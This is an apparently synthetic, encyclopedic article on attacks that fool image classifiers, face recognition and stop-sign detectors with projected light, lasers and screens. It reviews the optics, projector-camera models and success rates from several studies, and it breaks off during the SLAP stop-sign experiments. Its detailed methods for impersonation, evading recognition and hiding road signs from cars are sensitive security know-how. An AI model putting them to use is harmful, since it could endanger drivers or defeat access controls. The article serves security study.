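# Attacks on computer vision with projected light and screens

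## What the camera records and what an attacker can change

Light-based attacks on computer vision change the light that reaches a camera so that the software reading the camera's images gives a wrong answer. The attacker may use a projector, a laser, an LED lamp or a display screen. The attacker does not have to touch the object in view, the camera or the computer, and can end the effect by switching the source off. The software is nearly always a neural network, a model that has learned its task from many example images. An image classifier outputs one label for a whole picture. An object detector outputs a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score.

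### Changing a model's answer

A classifier computes a score for every label it has learned and outputs the label with the highest score. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) its highest-scoring label. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give the usual condition:

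f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The bound ε limits the size of the change, because an attacker who could replace the whole picture could get any label. The subscript p sets how that size is measured. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) lists three common choices: the number of pixels that differ (L0), the Euclidean distance between the two images (L2) and the largest difference at any single pixel (L∞). *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the model label the unchanged image correctly and that a person label both images correctly.

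An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, as in the condition above. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a label t that the attacker chose, so that f(x + δ) = t. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem for neural networks as finding the smallest change that produces the chosen label and keeps every pixel within its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it. Wang and colleagues consider targeted attacks harder, especially when the original and target classes lie far apart in the space where the model separates them.

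A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its learned parameters, to calculate how each pixel affects the scores. A black-box attack uses at most the model's outputs. The attacker tries an input, reads the label or scores, and adjusts the input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A program can send that many files to a web service quickly, but the queries take much longer when each one requires projecting a pattern and taking a photograph. Some attackers who shine lamps at a camera never see the model's outputs.

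An attacker who cannot edit the image file has to change the scene or the light. Much of the early work changed the scene with printed patterns. A printed perturbation is a fixed adversarial pattern made with paper, stickers or paint, such as black and white stickers on a road sign. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one visible region, either printed or shown on a screen.

The bound ε is poorly suited to attacks with light. *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles, Hooda and colleagues, 2020) dropped it for an attack with flickering lamps because people could not see the flicker, however strongly it affected the image. The LEDs, the chip that drove them and the camera's settings limited the attack instead.

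Most studies summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials, images or frames in which the attack has its intended effect. A lamp that works on half the frames of one video scores 50%, as does a lamp that works in ten of twenty separate trials, but the video is weaker evidence because its frames are nearly copies of each other.

### From the light source to the model

Light leaves the source and strikes a surface, and part of it travels on through the lens to the sensor. Sayles and colleagues describe the outcome for a single pixel in a short formula. Let l stand for how strongly the surface reflects at that point, α for the intensity of the ambient light (all light on the scene that the attacker does not control, measured in lux), β for the full intensity of the attacker's lamp, and s(t) for the lamp's setting at time t, from 0 for off to 1 for full. With tₑ for the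 exposure time and ρ for the gain of the sensor:

pixel value = ρ · l · (α · tₑ + β · ∫ s(t) dt)

The integral runs over the exposure. The factor l multiplies both terms, so a black surface reflects little of the attacker's light and a white one reflects a lot. Neither term in the brackets can be negative, so a lamp can brighten a point but not darken it. As α grows, the attacker's share of the pixel value shrinks. Wang and colleagues say that ambient light is what limits optical attacks in practice.

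The formula is a simplification. A projector's light output is not proportional to the pixel values in the picture file, and a surface may reflect red, green and blue differently from one spot to the next. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) reports that patterns computed in the conventional way do not work unless the attacker compensates for these effects. The paper does this with a projector-camera model, a function that predicts the camera image from the pattern sent to the projector.

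The sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which turn light into electric charge. Exposure time is how long a sensor row or the whole sensor collects light for one image, and a longer exposure gives a brighter picture. Frame rate is the number of images per second. At 30 frames per second, a new image begins about every 33 milliseconds. The exposure may fill only a small part of that interval, and the camera does not record light that arrives outside the exposure.

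Most cameras regulate their own exposure. A control system measures the light and lengthens or shortens the exposure time to suit (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021, *They See Me Rollin'*). An attacker can use this to darken parts of the image indirectly. A strong lamp in view makes the camera shorten its exposure, so anything the lamp does not reach comes out darker than before.

Sensors also respond to some light that people cannot see. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used infrared LEDs. The red, green and blue units of an ordinary camera sensor all react to infrared to some degree, so a face lit by these LEDs has purple spots in a photograph, but a person standing nearby does not see them.

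A global shutter exposes all rows of the sensor at once, while a rolling shutter exposes them one after another. Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, because a global shutter needs extra memory on the chip and costs more. If a sensor has 1,000 rows and each starts to collect light 20 microseconds after the row above it, the last row starts about 20 milliseconds after the first. Suppose the scene is lit by a lamp that repeatedly turns on for 5 milliseconds and off for 5. If each row collects light for 1 millisecond, the picture shows alternating bright and dark bands, each about 250 rows deep. If each row collects light for 10 milliseconds, the bands vanish, because every row takes in exactly one full cycle of the lamp and so receives the same amount of light. With a global shutter, the 1-millisecond exposure would make the whole frame brighter or darker, without bands. Köhler and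 colleagues point out that ordinary dimmed LED lighting produces such bands by accident, because many dimmers switch the LEDs on and off at high frequency.

A person in the same room sees a steady light because human vision also averages over time, which hides flicker above some rate. Each sensor row averages only over its own exposure, which can be far shorter, and neighboring rows average over slightly different periods. Fang and colleagues put the limit of human vision at 25 changes per second, but they mention the number in passing while describing another group's attack, and it does not replace a measured threshold.

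The sensor sends its raw readings to the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn them into the image a model receives. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) note in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that many ISPs are proprietary. An outsider can therefore rarely say how a given camera will process unusual light. Many ISPs perform temporal HDR, which combines several exposures of different lengths, taken in sequence, into one image with a high dynamic range. An attack can corrupt the image during this processing, before any recognition model receives it.

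The last stage is the model and whatever acts on its output, such as a door lock or a car's brakes. An attack can succeed at this stage without a recognition error in the usual sense. A phantom is a projected or displayed picture of a real object, such as a road sign, that a system treats as the object. A model that labels a projected stop sign "stop sign" has recognized the picture correctly, but the system is at fault for not checking whether a physical sign is there.

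### Where the light enters and how fast it changes

An attacker's light can enter this path at three places. It can fall on the object, as in the projector attack by Gnanasambandam and colleagues. The object's color and texture then limit the result. It can also go directly into the lens, as when Köhler and colleagues aimed a laser at cameras. This needs no reflecting surface but requires a clear line of sight to the camera. Finally, it can come from a screen in view, such as a tablet or a roadside billboard. A screen gives off its own light, so it needs no suitable surface, but the pattern cannot extend beyond the screen. The table of optical methods in the survey by Fang and colleagues has 22 entries from 2018 to 2022, and none of them uses a display screen.

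The attacks also differ in how fast the light changes. If the camera has a rolling shutter, light that changes within one frame affects some rows but not others. Light that changes between the exposures that make up a frame disrupts temporal HDR, which relies on steady lighting across those exposures. Light that changes from one frame to the next leaves each frame evenly lit but makes the frames differ from each other. Domeke and colleagues cite this kind of flashing as an attack on models that classify video.

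Researchers often use the word "dynamic" for two different kinds of light attack. In many, the attacker projects a still pattern and can only switch it on, switch it off or exchange it for another. The pattern doesn't need to change for the attack to work. Other attacks depend on variation in the light. Sayles and colleagues note that their attacker can stop the attack by keeping the lamp's output constant, which leaves the lamp on but removes the stripes from the image. An experimenter can test a still pattern with almost any camera, but a result with flickering light holds only for a particular kind of shutter and range of exposure times.

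### The first projector experiments

The study of projected-light attacks on image classifiers begins with Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, a short paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It was not the first use of light against a vision system. Zhou and colleagues had published their infrared attack on face recognition seven months earlier, and Nichols and Jasper themselves cite work from 2013 that used near-infrared light to evade face detection. They took an ordinary projector and searched for a visible pattern to throw onto an object. (Fang and colleagues list their light source as a laser spot, which is a mistake.)

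The work took place in an office with little control over the lighting. A projector lit the object, a webcam photographed it, and the ResNet38 classifier labelled the photograph. The labels came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small images in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck.

For the 2D trial, Nichols and Jasper fixed a printed picture of a horse to the wall and projected onto it a black square of 32 by 32 pixels containing one colored pixel. The projector was far enough away that this single pixel covered a sizeable patch of the scene and altered many pixels of the photograph. They chose the pixel's position and color using differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates, selects the best few, modifies them and tries again. They projected each candidate, photographed it and ran the photograph through the classifier. The search is a black-box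 method because it uses only the classifier's output. The attack lowered the classifier's probability for "horse" from 98% to 22%.

The 3D trial used a toy car instead of the picture. The probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to 43% and that of "truck" rose from 11% to 57%, so the top label changed, though only to the most similar of the other nine labels. Each of these results comes from one object in one position and measures a drop in probability rather than an attack success rate.

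A second round used one figurine for each of the ten classes. Nichols and Jasper had noticed that distance and orientation alone, with no added light, could change the classifier's output a great deal. They therefore placed each figurine where it scored highest, dimmed the projector with a filter and changed the background of the pattern from black to white. They compared ambient light, plain white light from the projector, white light with a randomly placed square, and white light with a square chosen by the search. Each of the simpler conditions got 20 photographs and the search got 200. Light disrupted 6 of the 10 classes, and the mean probability of the true class moved as follows:

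| Class | Ambient light | Plain white light | Random square | Searched square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

Plain white light accounted for most of the effect. The searched square gave the lowest mean only for the deer and the dog. The comparison slightly understates how well the search did, because its mean includes the poor candidates it tried along the way. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that the computed pattern mattered, and better evidence that a small classifier can fail when a bright lamp lights the scene.

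The count of six includes truck, although the attack never met the standard condition for that class. The truck's lowest score in any photograph was 0.507, more than half of the total probability, so "truck" always remained the top label. The scores for the other four classes, automobile, bird, horse and ship, hardly changed under any of the lights. Automobile and horse had been the successes of the first round, which used a yellow car instead of a red one and a print of a horse instead of a figurine. Nichols and Jasper could not tell whether the resistance was due to the classes or to the particular toys.

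The researchers deliberately chose an easy target, a low-resolution model that chooses among ten dissimilar labels. They also ran the photographs through a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, and saw its top label change under the added light. They gave no scores for that test because the ten classes had no exact counterparts among the larger model's labels.

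## Projecting a computed pattern onto an object

Nichols and Jasper found their patterns by trial and error, projecting and photographing each candidate. Most later projector attacks compute the pattern in advance. The attacker calculates a change using a white-box method of the kind developed for image files, then tries to produce that change on a real object, but simply projecting it usually fails.

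### Why a pattern computed on pixels fails

A projector's light output is approximately proportional to a power of the pixel value. With an exponent of 2.2, a common value for displays, a pixel set to half its maximum produces only 22% of the full light. A perturbation consists largely of small differences between neighboring pixels, which the projector enlarges in bright areas and shrinks in dark ones.

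The surface then alters the colors. A red sweater reflects much of the red light that falls on it but little of the green, so the green parts of a pattern nearly disappear. Cameras also separate colors imperfectly, so pure red light from the projector slightly raises the green and blue readings.

A computed perturbation also makes some pixels darker, which added light cannot do. The usual remedy is to light the scene with uniform gray from the projector first, so that the camera records less light wherever the pattern is darker than the gray. Researchers treat the gray-lit scene as the normal one and judge how noticeable a pattern is by comparison with it, although someone in the room would see the gray light come on.

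A perturbation computed on an image file can include changes in places the projector's light cannot reach. Huang and Ling (2020) give an example in *SPAA*, where they wanted a classifier to label a bucket "mushroom". Part of the perturbation they computed on the photograph lay in the bucket's shadow, which the projector could not light.

### The projector-camera model

With a projector-camera model, the attacker can allow for these effects while computing the pattern. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, write such a model out in full. In simplified notation, p is the value sent to the projector for one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, and I is the value the camera records at the corresponding point:

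E = κ ∗ (G · p^γ)

L = r · cos θ · E

I = clip((L + A)^(1/γ′), 0, 1)

E is the light that arrives at the surface. The exponent γ, the projector's gamma, converts the pixel value into light, and G is the projector's power. The symbol κ ∗ stands for blur, which washes out very fine detail because each projector pixel spills some light onto its neighbors.

L is the part of that light that the surface reflects toward the camera. The reflectance r depends on the color and roughness of the surface and on the directions of the incoming and outgoing light. θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The pattern weakens as θ grows, which happens where the object curves away from the projector.

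A is the ambient light that the surface reflects to the camera, plus light that has bounced off other objects. The exponent 1/γ′ is the camera's own gamma, which brightens dark tones. Clipping limits the result to the range 0 to 1, so adding light to a point that already has a value of 1 under the gray light does not change it.

In a hypothetical example, a surface with r = 0.5 directly faces the projector, there is no blur, G = 1, A = 0.1 and both gammas are 2.2. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the camera's reading from 0.49 to 0.54, about half the change in the file. With four times the ambient light, the reading rises only from 0.74 to 0.77. With the original ambient light but a surface that reflects a tenth as much of both the projected and ambient light, it rises from 0.17 to 0.19.

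To use the model in an attack, the attacker chains it to the classifier. The model turns a pattern into a predicted photograph, and the classifier scores the photograph. Since every step is a known formula, the attacker can compute how a small change to each projector pixel would move the score. Starting from plain gray, p₀, the search looks for the pattern that minimizes

S(I(p)) + D(I(p), I(p₀))

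In an untargeted attack, S is the classifier's score for the true label. In a targeted attack, S is the negative of the score for the chosen label. D measures how much the predicted photograph differs from the gray-lit scene. After every step, the attacker clips the projector values to the range from 0 to 1. The attacker projects only the finished pattern.

The same search would be impractically slow with real photographs. A pattern of 256 by 256 pixels in three colors has 196,608 values, and Huang and Ling point out that a single step would require one projection and one photograph per value. At the rate they took their own photographs, nearly three per second, each step would take about 20 hours.

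### OPAD and what it cannot reach

Gnanasambandam and colleagues obtained their model by measurement. In their method, OPAD (from "optical adversarial attack"), p and c are the three color values sent to the projector and recorded by the camera at one point:

c = V · M(p) + b

M contains the projector's response curve for each color. V is a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how much the projector's red, green and blue each contribute to the camera's red, green and blue. b accounts for background light. Both V and b differ from point to point.

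Six projected pictures are enough to measure all of this. Four are a uniform gray and three versions of it, each with a different color made stronger. Comparing photographs of these four shows how each color spreads over the camera's three channels. The other two, a brighter gray and a picture containing all 256 brightness levels, give the response curve. The curve would otherwise have required 256 pictures, but the researchers needed fewer because it is a property of the projector and is the same everywhere in the scene. The measurements became unstable near both ends of the brightness range, so the researchers used only the middle.

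The model also shows which colors the attacker can produce. At any one point, the permitted projector values fill a cube, with red, green and blue each running from 0 to 1. The response curves stretch the cube into a box, V skews the box, and b shifts it. The resulting solid contains every color that the projector can make the camera record there. OPAD runs an ordinary digital attack on the photograph but keeps each step within this solid by converting the desired photograph into projector values, clipping them to the permitted range and converting them back.

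An attack can succeed only if the colors that projection can produce on the object extend across the boundary between the true label and the wrong one. Gnanasambandam and colleagues use this condition to explain that a bright red shirt is hard to attack because its red reading is already near the maximum. A shiny apple is hard to attack because it reflects the light like a mirror. In both cases, the range of reachable colors is very narrow. Rough fabric is easier to attack because it responds well to light.

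They overstate their result when they claim to know exactly which objects can be attacked and which cannot. Their geometric argument concerns a linear classifier with two labels, and the networks they attacked are far more complicated. The limit on reachable colors applies to any classifier, but it cannot be used to work out how far away a given network's decision boundary is.

Their main experiment covered a cardigan, a teddy bear, a basketball and a mug. For each object they made 16 targeted white-box attacks, with four target labels, two classifiers and two ways of limiting the size of the change. Of the 64 attacks, 31 succeeded:

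| Object | Successful attacks out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Cardigan | 16 |
| Basketball | 8 |
| Mug | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 3 |

The choice of classifier mattered much less, with 17 successes out of 32 against one network and 14 out of 32 against the other. The researchers therefore attribute the failures to the optics. That explanation is convincing for the mug but less so for the plush bear, which was the hardest object even though it seems to belong with the easy fabrics.

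A separate test supports the point-by-point color model. The researchers tried to get a book classified as each of 15 randomly chosen labels. OPAD succeeded for 10 of them, while a method that applied the same color correction to the whole scene succeeded for 3.

They also concluded that such an attack could not go unnoticed. Some of the light must make up for losses at the surface and in the projector, which a digital attack does not have. The amount of light needed also depends on the target. A fairly weak pattern was enough to get the book classified as a "comic book", while "pretzel" needed a stronger one.

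In another trial, a pattern projected onto a metal stop sign still worked when the researchers moved the camera by 30 degrees. It also worked at four of five sensitivity settings, but failed at the highest, where many pixels were saturated. It also failed when the camera zoomed far out and the sign filled only a small part of the picture.

### SPAA and the attempt to hide the pattern

Huang and Ling replaced the measured formula with a neural network that learns to predict what the camera will record. For each scene, they projected 500 different pictures and photographed the results. One part of the network learns which projector pixel lands at which point of the photograph, and another learns the changes in color and brightness. The network also receives a map of the places that the projector's light reaches directly, so it does not place a pattern in the shadows. The model holds only for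 the scene, lighting and camera position of the training photographs.

SPAA, short for "stealthy projector-based adversarial attack", alternates between fooling the classifier and hiding the pattern. In a targeted attack, each of the 50 steps pushes the classifier toward the target label if its confidence in that label is below 90% or the change to the photograph is still smaller than a set minimum. Otherwise, the step makes the change less visible. The result is the least visible pattern that still fools the classifier. Huang and Ling also tried minimizing a weighted sum of both aims, but this worked less well.

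Although the attack is meant to be hard to notice, it includes the 90% requirement and the minimum size because the learned model is imperfect. A pattern that only just succeeds in the simulation is likely to fail on the real object.

The tests covered 13 scenes about 1.5 meters from the projector and camera. For each of three classifiers, Huang and Ling made ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack per scene, which gives 130 targeted and 13 untargeted attempts per classifier. They compared SPAA with a two-step method that computes a perturbation on the photograph and then uses another learned network to find a matching projector picture. The rows below show the SPAA setting whose changes were closest in size to those of the two-step method, and the setting with the largest changes:

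| Method | Inception v3, targeted | ResNet-18, targeted | VGG-16, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 20.00% | 40.77% | 33.85% |
| SPAA, similar size of change | 67.69% | 92.31% | 83.08% |
| SPAA, largest change | 76.92% | 97.69% | 94.62% |

In untargeted attacks, the two-step method already succeeded on 11 of 13 scenes against Inception v3 and on all 13 against the other two networks. Computing the pattern through the projector-camera model therefore helped mainly when the attacker wanted a particular label.

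Huang and Ling also repeated the search used by Nichols and Jasper, this time against classifiers with 1,000 labels. Enlarging the single colored pixel to a 41-by-41 block did not help much. The search produced no successful targeted attacks, and only one to three successful untargeted attacks out of 13 per classifier.

The SPAA paper lists sensitivity to ambient light as a limitation of the method. The learned model includes the room's lighting, so its predictions become less accurate when that lighting changes, for example when someone opens a curtain.

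### More than one classifier

An attacker may not know which of several classifiers a system uses, or the system may combine several. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compute a single pattern against three networks at once. For an untargeted attack, they look for a pattern that lowers the weighted sum of the networks' scores for the true label.

Li and colleagues found targeted attacks harder. A pattern meant to get a teddy bear classified as a "rooster" could produce "hen" instead, because it had raised the scores of both birds. They therefore rescaled the scores during the calculation so that the chosen label had to score well above similar ones.

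CAPAA also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the object that most influence the classifiers. This should help if the camera moves, because a pattern on the background can drop out of view or disappear behind the object.

The test used 10 objects and 7 camera settings: the original position, four other angles up to 30 degrees to either side, and two other focal lengths. Untargeted attacks with CAPAA succeeded in 82.02% of tests on average, compared with 64.68% for SPAA. Concentrating the pattern made it less visible but did not raise the success rate, since a version without this step also reached 82.02%. The gain came from the combined score, since a version that attacked one classifier at a time reached 61.75%.

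The comparison with SPAA needs some caution. Li and colleagues write that they let SPAA attack each classifier individually, which should have given it an advantage. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers make 210 tests, but one of SPAA's reported success rates, 68.73%, is impossible with 210 tests and possible with 630. Each SPAA pattern was probably also tested on the two classifiers it was not designed for, in which case a lower average is to be expected.

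The "CA" in CAPAA stands for "classifier-agnostic", which also overstates what the method can do. The attacker has full access to the three networks used to compute the pattern. Against four other networks, the success rate ranged from 29.29% to 58.21%, only two to four percentage points above SPAA. Li and colleagues state that CAPAA does not fully solve the problem of a moving camera, because it computes the pattern for a single position.

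### More than one viewpoint

Han and colleagues wanted a pattern that works from camera positions the attacker has not tried. Their method, VIPA ("view-invariant projector-based adversarial attack"), models the scene in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of small, soft-edged disks, each with a position, direction, size and opacity. They also give each disk a color and a roughness, so the model can calculate how the disk reflects the projector's light toward any viewpoint.

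To fit the model, the researchers photograph the object from 18 positions. At each position they project black, white, gray, a calibration pattern and a colored picture that is different each time. The software adjusts the disks together with the projector's gamma, power and blur until the predicted photographs match the real ones. More photographs would not necessarily help, because the projected light changes the object's appearance and the software can fail to match the views if there are too many.

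The attack takes 30 steps. At each step, the model predicts the scene from all 18 positions, and three classifiers score every prediction. The attack then updates the pattern using the average over the views. As in SPAA, the steps alternate between fooling the classifiers and hiding the pattern, but VIPA pushes toward the wrong answer until every combination of view and classifier passes the required confidence.

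Han and colleagues tested VIPA on five scenes, with objects ranging from flat surfaces to three-dimensional shapes. They photographed each scene from 20 randomly chosen positions not used to build the model. In the scene with an envelope, for example, the camera was 0.63 to 0.75 meters away and up to 57 degrees to the side. Inception v3, ViT and ConvNeXt v2 classified the photographs, and each classification counted as one trial. With three settings for the size of the change, each method had 900 trials for untargeted attacks and 900 for targeted ones.

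| Method | Pattern | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | One for each classifier | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | One for all three | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA, single-classifier version | One for each classifier | 67.11% | 21.78% |
| VIPA | One for all three | 74.89% | 32.00% |

The photographs changed by similar amounts under all of these methods, so VIPA's advantage did not come from stronger projection. Its joint pattern even outperformed the patterns made for one classifier at a time. Perhaps a pattern made to fool several networks relies less on small details that the model predicts wrongly.

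A further experiment varied the number of viewpoints in the calculation. Han and colleagues had already taken the original scenes apart, so they built three new ones:

| Viewpoints used to compute the pattern | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% |

Success rose with every increase in the number of views, and the pattern became slightly more visible. This is good evidence that computing the pattern over many views helps, because the scenes and the model stayed the same.

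The two tables also show that the results depend on the scene. With 18 viewpoints, VIPA scored 90.93% on the new scenes and 74.89% on the old ones, a difference of 16 points, which is about as large as its lead over SPAA. The 900 trials come from only five scenes, and the 20 photographs of a scene under a given pattern resemble each other. Bingyao Huang is an author of SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA, so the comparisons among them come from a single research group.

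VIPA worked poorly on dark surfaces, such as the brown and black areas of a basketball. These absorb most of the light, so the software gets poor outlines. The dense leaves of a potted plant caused similar errors because they hide parts of the plant from many viewpoints. None of the compared methods could get a teddy bear classified as "sunscreen", which Han and colleagues attribute to how different the two look. The object must also stay exactly in place, because even a slight shift puts the pattern in the wrong spot. When that happened, the researchers often had to restart the whole procedure.

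### Projection onto faces

A face cannot keep this still, but an attacker who projects onto his own face can at least adjust his position to suit the projector. A face recognition system converts a photograph into a list of numbers, compares it with the list stored for an enrolled person and accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The attacker may want to pass as someone else (impersonation) or avoid a match with himself (obfuscation).

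Nguyen, Arora and colleagues tested both with 50 people and a webcam in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020). To line up the pattern, they matched points on the face between the camera's view and the projector's. For color, they projected sample colors onto a white background, photographed them and computed one correction for the whole picture. This simple correction doesn't account for how skin reflects light, and OPAD later outperformed it on the book.

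To allow for head movements, they averaged shifted, turned and resized copies of the attacker's photograph and computed the pattern using both the average and the original. This was faster than evaluating every copy separately. They also changed the brightness slightly at random at each step, which made the pattern less sensitive to the lighting.

Each person then moved naturally in front of the camera for about 30 seconds. At the threshold used, the system would wrongly accept a stranger in 0.01% of comparisons. The researchers had full access to the models of two open-source systems, FaceNet and SphereFace. They attacked a commercial system with patterns computed on FaceNet.

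| Attempt | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonating one of three celebrities, chosen at random | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonating the five most similar faces in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
| Avoiding a match with oneself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

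These rates count an attempt as successful if even one photograph scored above the threshold. That standard makes sense for a phone or a door lock, which an impostor has to fool only once, but it would be a poor one for avoiding recognition by a surveillance camera, which can identify a person from a single frame. Nguyen and colleagues also report no comparison with plain light. Plain light is unlikely to make someone resemble a particular celebrity, but it might well prevent a match, as it prevented correct labels in Nichols and Jasper's experiments.

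Some attempts failed because the light covered so much of the face that the system did not detect a face. Patterns limited to the cheeks or forehead did better. Other attempts failed because strong room lighting washed out the projection, the projector was out of focus, or the person had turned too far away.

*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes skin reflectance in its model. The method computes a three-dimensional texture for the attacker's face and simulates how the projected light combines with daylight on the skin. According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025), the calculation multiplies the light at each wavelength by the share that skin reflects, then converts the result into red, green and blue. The reflectance curve describes Asian skin, so the calculation would need other data for other skin tones.

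ProjAttacker also models the camera's image signal processor (ISP), which the models for objects reduce to a gamma curve. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,270 pairs of images from an ISP simulator to imitate the processing under different settings for color, contrast and noise removal. Random shifts and rotations during the calculation make the pattern less sensitive to poor alignment. The pattern contains eyebrows, eyes and a nose, which the attacker lines up with his own. Liu and colleagues report that alignment errors were negligible in 50 physical tests.

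They argue that a projector is better suited than a mask to passing liveness detection, the check that a real person is in front of the camera, because projected light leaves the face exposed. Changing the projected pattern is also quicker than making another mask.

Some face recognition systems measure depth with structured light. They project a known pattern onto the face and calculate the face's shape from how the pattern bends. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (2023) describes an attack that projects extra structured light onto the face. The attack computes this light by taking into account how the system calculates depth, how skin reflects light, and how the head might move.

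### Time needed to compute a pattern

A projector can switch between finished patterns in a fraction of a second, but preparing them takes much longer. For SPAA, photographing a scene 500 times took 3 minutes, and training the model on three graphics cards took another 6.5 minutes. Huang and Ling then computed all 33 patterns for the scene (ten targeted and one untargeted for each of three classifiers) in 34 seconds, with many computed in parallel.

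VIPA is slower because it renders 18 views at every step. On a laptop, Han and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to fit the model of a scene and another 30 to 45 minutes to calculate the attack, not counting the time to photograph the object from 18 positions. An attacker could store several patterns and switch between them, but could not compute a new one in time to respond to a passing car or person.

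Han and colleagues also set a delay of 200 milliseconds between showing a pattern and taking the photograph. A video camera running at 30 frames per second would record six frames in that time. The results therefore cover only steady patterns, not frames recorded while the projector is changing from one picture to the next.

Nguyen and colleagues call their attack on face recognition "real-time", and it is closer to that than the others. After calibration, their program computed the pattern on the spot from a new photograph of the attacker. The pattern then stayed the same for the whole 30 seconds, and the projector did not follow the face. The attack still worked during head movements because the program had allowed for them when it computed the pattern.

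## Brightness, distance and daylight

A projected pattern can fool a model only if enough of the light on the object comes from the projector. That share depends on the projector's output, the area it lights and the ambient light.

### The light budget

Lumens measure the total visible light that a source gives off. Lux measures how much light arrives at a surface, and one lux is one lumen per square meter. The illuminance that a projector adds to a surface is therefore

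illuminance = light output ÷ lit area

A 3,000-lumen projector lighting 2 square meters adds 1,500 lux. At twice the distance with the same lens, the picture is twice as wide and twice as high, so the same light covers four times the area and adds only 375 lux. The projector's share of all the light on the surface is then:

| Ambient light | Share when the projector adds 1,500 lux | Share at twice the distance |
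|---|---|---|
| 10 lux (street lighting) | 99% | 97% |
| 1,000 lux | 60% | 27% |
| 50,000 lux (daylight) | 3% | 0.7% |

A lens's throw ratio, the distance to the surface divided by the width of the picture, determines how fast the picture grows with distance. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used an indoor projector with a throw ratio of at most 1.26. At 10 meters, its picture would be about 8 meters wide, and most of the light would miss a road sign.

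Longer lenses concentrate the light. *GhostImage* (2020) reached a throw ratio of 20 by fitting a camera's zoom lens to a projector, and *DoubleStar* (2021) reached 30 in the same way. Both aimed the projector at the camera, which is a much smaller target than a sign. On a sign, narrowing the beam stops helping once the picture is no larger than the sign. After that, more illuminance requires more lumens.

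Tilting the surface away from the projector spreads the light over a larger area, which halves the illuminance at 60 degrees. Poor focus blurs the pattern but hardly changes the total light. A gray surface reflects the same fraction of projected and ambient light, so its reflectance does not change the projector's share of the reflected light, although a colored surface can change it.

### How SLAP computes a pattern for a stop sign

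*SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), by Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), has the most detailed measurements of how ambient light limits a projector attack. The researchers wanted to stop an approaching car's software from detecting a stop sign.

Their projector-camera model is a small neural network that predicts the color the camera will record from the sign's own color and the projected color. To collect training data, they projected 27 plain colors onto the sign and filmed the results. They used the median of 10 frames to suppress sensor noise, and left 10 frames without projection between colors because the camera took several frames to adjust after each change. The trained model's error was below 1% per color channel. Filming and training each took less than two minutes.

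A stop sign has essentially two colors, so the model includes two ranges of achievable colors. The red area can become various shades of red, and the white lettering and border can also turn bluish. A sticker is less limited because it can be black or white anywhere on the sign.

The pattern also has to work from many viewpoints. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore minimized an average over artificial road scenes, which in simplified notation is

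average over b and m of J(b + m · P(x, p)) + λ · ‖P(x, p) − x‖ + TV(p)

Here x is the image of the unlit sign, p is the pattern, and P(x, p) is the predicted appearance of the sign under the pattern. A random transformation m changes the view, and b is a random road background. J is the model's score for "stop sign". The term with λ limits how much the sign changes. TV (total variation) penalizes abrupt differences within the pattern, which camera blur would erase.

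The random views covered angles of up to 30 degrees, small rotations, changes in brightness and a range of apparent sizes. The researchers stretched the sign slightly, because many detectors squeeze a rectangular camera image into a square. They divided the pattern into 25 by 25 cells of uniform color so that it would still work when the sign looked small. For the detector YOLOv3, the whole calculation took less than 10 minutes on one graphics card.

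### Success at five light levels

The main tests took place in a lecture theater, with a real 60-centimeter stop sign and a projector 2 meters away. The projector was rated at up to 4,000 lumens, but the researchers measured about 2,200 at its default settings. At maximum zoom, its white light added about 800 lux to the sign. The lit area must therefore have been about 2.75 square meters, so nearly 90% of the light missed the sign.

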